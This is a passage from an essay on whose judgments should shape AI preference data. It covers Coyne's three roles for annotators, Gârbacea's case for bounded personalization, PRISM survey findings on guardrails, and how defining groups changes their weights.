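- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. If a designer disagrees with a label, the designer can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help the designers find something out. It may be a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people find a word offensive.
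- **Authority.** Annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves, much like a small legislature. Their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken.

A single annotator has no such authority. Coyne argues that a group of annotators can acquire it if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their verdict. The verdict must still reflect a reasonable view of the question, so a panel asked to judge harmfulness could not judge spelling instead.

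An invented case shows how much the role matters. A user asks for the lyrics of a popular song, and the response includes a slur. Of 100 annotators, 30 rate the response harmful. Those 30 include nine of the ten annotators who belong to the group the slur insults, and 21 of the other 90. The group makes up 2% of the population.

| Role | Question for annotators | Who belongs in the evaluation | Result |
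|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this break the developer's policy? | The developer's staff, or people who judge as they do | Harmless, if the policy permits quotation |
| Evidence about harm | Would this hurt anyone? | People in a position to know | Probably harmful |
| Evidence about opinion | Would people find this harmful? | A representative sample | About 25% would |
| Authority | Should the assistant be allowed to write this? | A random or representative panel | Allowed, by majority vote |

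If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgment, the 30 who disagree with the policy have made mistakes, and the developer should test annotators against its own labels and drop those who often differ. On this view, an annotator pool that matches the public has no special value, and Coyne considers complaints about annotator demographics misplaced.

If the question is whether the response would hurt anyone, the ten members of the insulted group probably know more than the other 90. The evaluation then needs diversity, which Coyne distinguishes from proportional representation. It should include enough people with relevant experience, even if the group is a tiny part of the population. Adding people without that experience could make the majority's answer less accurate. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority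 is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each is right only 40% of the time.

If the question is what the community thinks, each group's opinion counts in proportion to its share of the population. The insulted group supplied 10% of the annotators but makes up 2% of the population, so reweighting lowers the estimate from 30% to 25%. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage, because a label of "harmless" would hide the division of opinion that the developer wants to learn about. For the same reason, low agreement between annotators is not evidence of bad data.

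If annotators have authority, a 70 to 30 vote permits the response, and so does the reweighted vote. Coyne calls majority rule the default way to settle disagreements but accepts that some philosophers reject it and that fairness may require giving a minority extra weight. A developer that had promised to follow the panel could not overrule it just because an executive disliked the result.

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of an evaluation. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Selecting annotators who agreed with the researchers suited that aim, but presenting those annotators' judgments as public opinion would be self-defeating. Coyne warns that a developer who did this could appear to hand responsibility to the public while keeping most of the control.

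Evidence and authority can both be reasons to respect the same judgment. A jury's verdict, for example, can deserve respect both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members were chosen at random. Designers may also want to track an independent standard of harm, in which case extending their judgment means finding people who know about harm rather than people who resemble the designers.

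Coyne proposes separate data pipelines for different questions. Designers would extend their own taste on matters of style, partly because the product belongs to them. Annotators would supply evidence on factual accuracy and offensiveness, and a representative panel would have authority over whether the assistant takes sides on political controversies. A single average over these questions gives the same people the same weight on questions about drug doses as on questions about elections. Separate evaluations would avoid this, but someone still has to decide how much each one counts in the final model. Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles fits that decision too. In practice the developer will usually make it, which limits any authority the panel has.

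The three roles also leave out one reason to include people in an evaluation, which is to find out how well the system serves them. When a hospital measures whether its patients recover, it doesn't treat them as medical experts or give them power over its policies. Coyne places group robust preference optimization under authority because Ramesh and colleagues defend it as a way to avoid disadvantaging any group, but the method gave no one in the five countries any say. It seems better to regard the groups' members as beneficiaries, and the arguments of Harsanyi, Rawls and Parfit are about beneficiaries too. A developer could reasonably train a medical assistant on doctors' labels and evaluate it on how well all kinds of patients understood its answers.

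### Learning each person's preferences

Weighting groups would matter less if each user could have a different assistant. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled judgments serves an average user who does not exist. Some people want formal notation and others want an analogy, and neither group is wrong. To support the claim that no method of aggregation is neutral, she cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not transfer directly to reward models.

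A simple calculation strengthens her case. Suppose 60% of people are in the majority on each of several questions of style, and their answers to different questions are unrelated. Then only 22% of people are in the majority on all of three questions, and fewer than 1% on all of ten. An assistant that always followed the majority would suit almost nobody completely, and most of the people it failed would not belong to any recognized minority.

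Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. She cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. The claim is convincing for private matters such as tone or length, provided the system infers each user's preferences correctly and protects their data. It is less convincing when people share an outcome, when the system has little information about them, or when their preferences affect someone else.

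Some answers must be shared, such as a letter a school sends to all parents or a company's policy on when its assistant refuses a request. Gârbacea proposes bounded personalization, in which style, format and technical level can vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety must be the same for everyone. She suggests setting the bounds through transparent deliberation that people can contest.

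This leaves fewer questions that need a common answer, but they are among the most disputed. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 11% of PRISM participants mentioned guardrails, the restrictions on what an AI will discuss. Of those, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed views. One participant complained that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A rule meant to protect a minority can fail its members, so a developer cannot assume that stricter guardrails benefit vulnerable people.

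The participants' answers also suggest a compromise, which is to let users change the defaults. Many distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, and some wanted to be able to override restrictions after a warning. Someone must still decide whom a default should suit, but that decision matters less if users can easily change the default. This approach would work well for whether the assistant should seem human. Of the 15% of participants who raised the subject, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% did not, and an adjustable default could satisfy both groups.

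Demand for personalization is harder to judge. About 12% of participants asked for some form of customization and 1% rejected it. But the survey question invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, and many of the 12% asked only for that kind of adaptation.

A new user has supplied no judgments, and 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, cannot reveal much about dozens of preferences, some of which may be unstable. Gârbacea replies that a system can learn from a few well-chosen questions and from other users with similar tastes. This makes personalization feasible, but it again depends partly on data from the wider population.

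Suppose 60% of earlier users preferred direct answers, and the system starts each new user with the equivalent of ten comparisons, six for directness and four for nuance. A new user who wants nuance has to choose it three times before the system predicts that preference, because directness then falls below half, to 6 out of 13. If 90% of earlier users had preferred directness, it would take nine choices. People with unusual tastes therefore get worse service for longer, and some may leave before the system has learned what they want.

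When a system adapts to each user, it still matters whose judgments shape its starting point and how valuable feedback from people like the new user is. But the developer should measure how much feedback helps the system adapt quickly to each person. The most useful feedback could include some that does little to improve the average prediction.

**Preferences that harm others.** Suppose 90 people each gain 1 unit of enjoyment from jokes that demean ten others, who each lose 8. The gains total 90 and the losses 80, so a simple sum favors the jokes. Rawls describes the treatment of such enjoyment as a basic difference between utilitarianism and his own theory. A utilitarian weighs pleasure in discrimination along with every other desire and rejects it only if the total comes out worse. For Rawls, "the interests requiring the violation of justice have no value", so the 90 units don't count.

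Personalization could make the problem worse, because it would give the jokes to the people who want them. Gârbacea would forbid this by separating preferences that mainly affect the user from those that affect other people. The distinction is sound but hard to apply. A preference for a persuasive tone is harmless in a cover letter but harmful in a scam. Someone who wants an assistant to agree with them may mostly affect themselves, but if millions of people want the same, public debate could suffer.

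Uniform models have social effects too. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. She argues that forcing everyone to use a model built for the majority is itself a form of manipulation. That claim seems overstated, since a personalized model could exploit a profile of one person's fears and biases, which a uniform model does not need.

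When a developer excludes harmful preferences from an evaluation, it should remove only the harmful judgments and keep the people who made them, because someone who enjoys a cruel joke may have reasonable views on how to explain a tax form. The developer should also publish the rule it used, because "harmful" could easily become a label for any opinion it dislikes.

### Who defines the groups

Weighting groups equally gives power to whoever draws the boundaries. If three groups each have a third of the weight and someone splits one of them in two, its members' combined weight rises to a half. Worst-group measures also depend on the boundaries, because splitting a group can reveal a badly served subgroup that the group's average had hidden.

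Most people also belong to several groups. Suppose that among 100 users, 50 are over 60, ten speak Spanish, and two are in both groups. A developer wants to protect both groups and gives each group half of the weight.

| Users | Number | Weight of each person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 and Spanish-speaking | 2 | 6% |
| Spanish-speaking only | 8 | 5% |
| Over 60 only | 48 | 1% |
| Neither | 42 | 0% |

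The 42 people in neither group have no influence, which the developer may not have intended. Belonging to both groups gives little protection under a worst-group rule. If the two older Spanish speakers have a loss of 1.5 and everyone else has 0.3, the average loss is 0.35 for people over 60 and 0.54 for Spanish speakers. Neither average shows how badly the model serves the two people who belong to both groups. Defining the overlap as a third group would show it, but that group would contain only two people.

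Coyne's roles suggest who should define the groups. A developer extending its own judgment can use whatever categories it finds useful. If it wants evidence, it should look for groups that differ in what they know or think, and these may not match census categories. Where annotators have authority, the people represented should help draw the boundaries, because a panel is hardly independent if the developer decides which differences count. Clustering people by their past choices can find shared tastes, but it may miss a group whose members face the same danger and disagree about everything else.

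Minority preferences often deserve extra weight, but not merely because few people hold them. The minority may have more at stake or know something that others do not, or an assistant may be able to serve it with almost no loss to anyone else. A preference for false medical advice does not deserve more weight because it is rare, and a small group of wealthy users with unusual tastes is not the least advantaged group in Rawls's sense.

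Another reason is that the same people may lose every time. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. Suppose an assistant settles ten questions by majority, each by 70% to 30%. If opinions on the ten questions are unrelated, the chance that a given person loses all ten is about one in 170,000. But if the same people are in the minority each time, 30% of users lose all ten. The vote totals are identical in both cases, so a developer can distinguish between the cases only by recording which judgments came from the same person.
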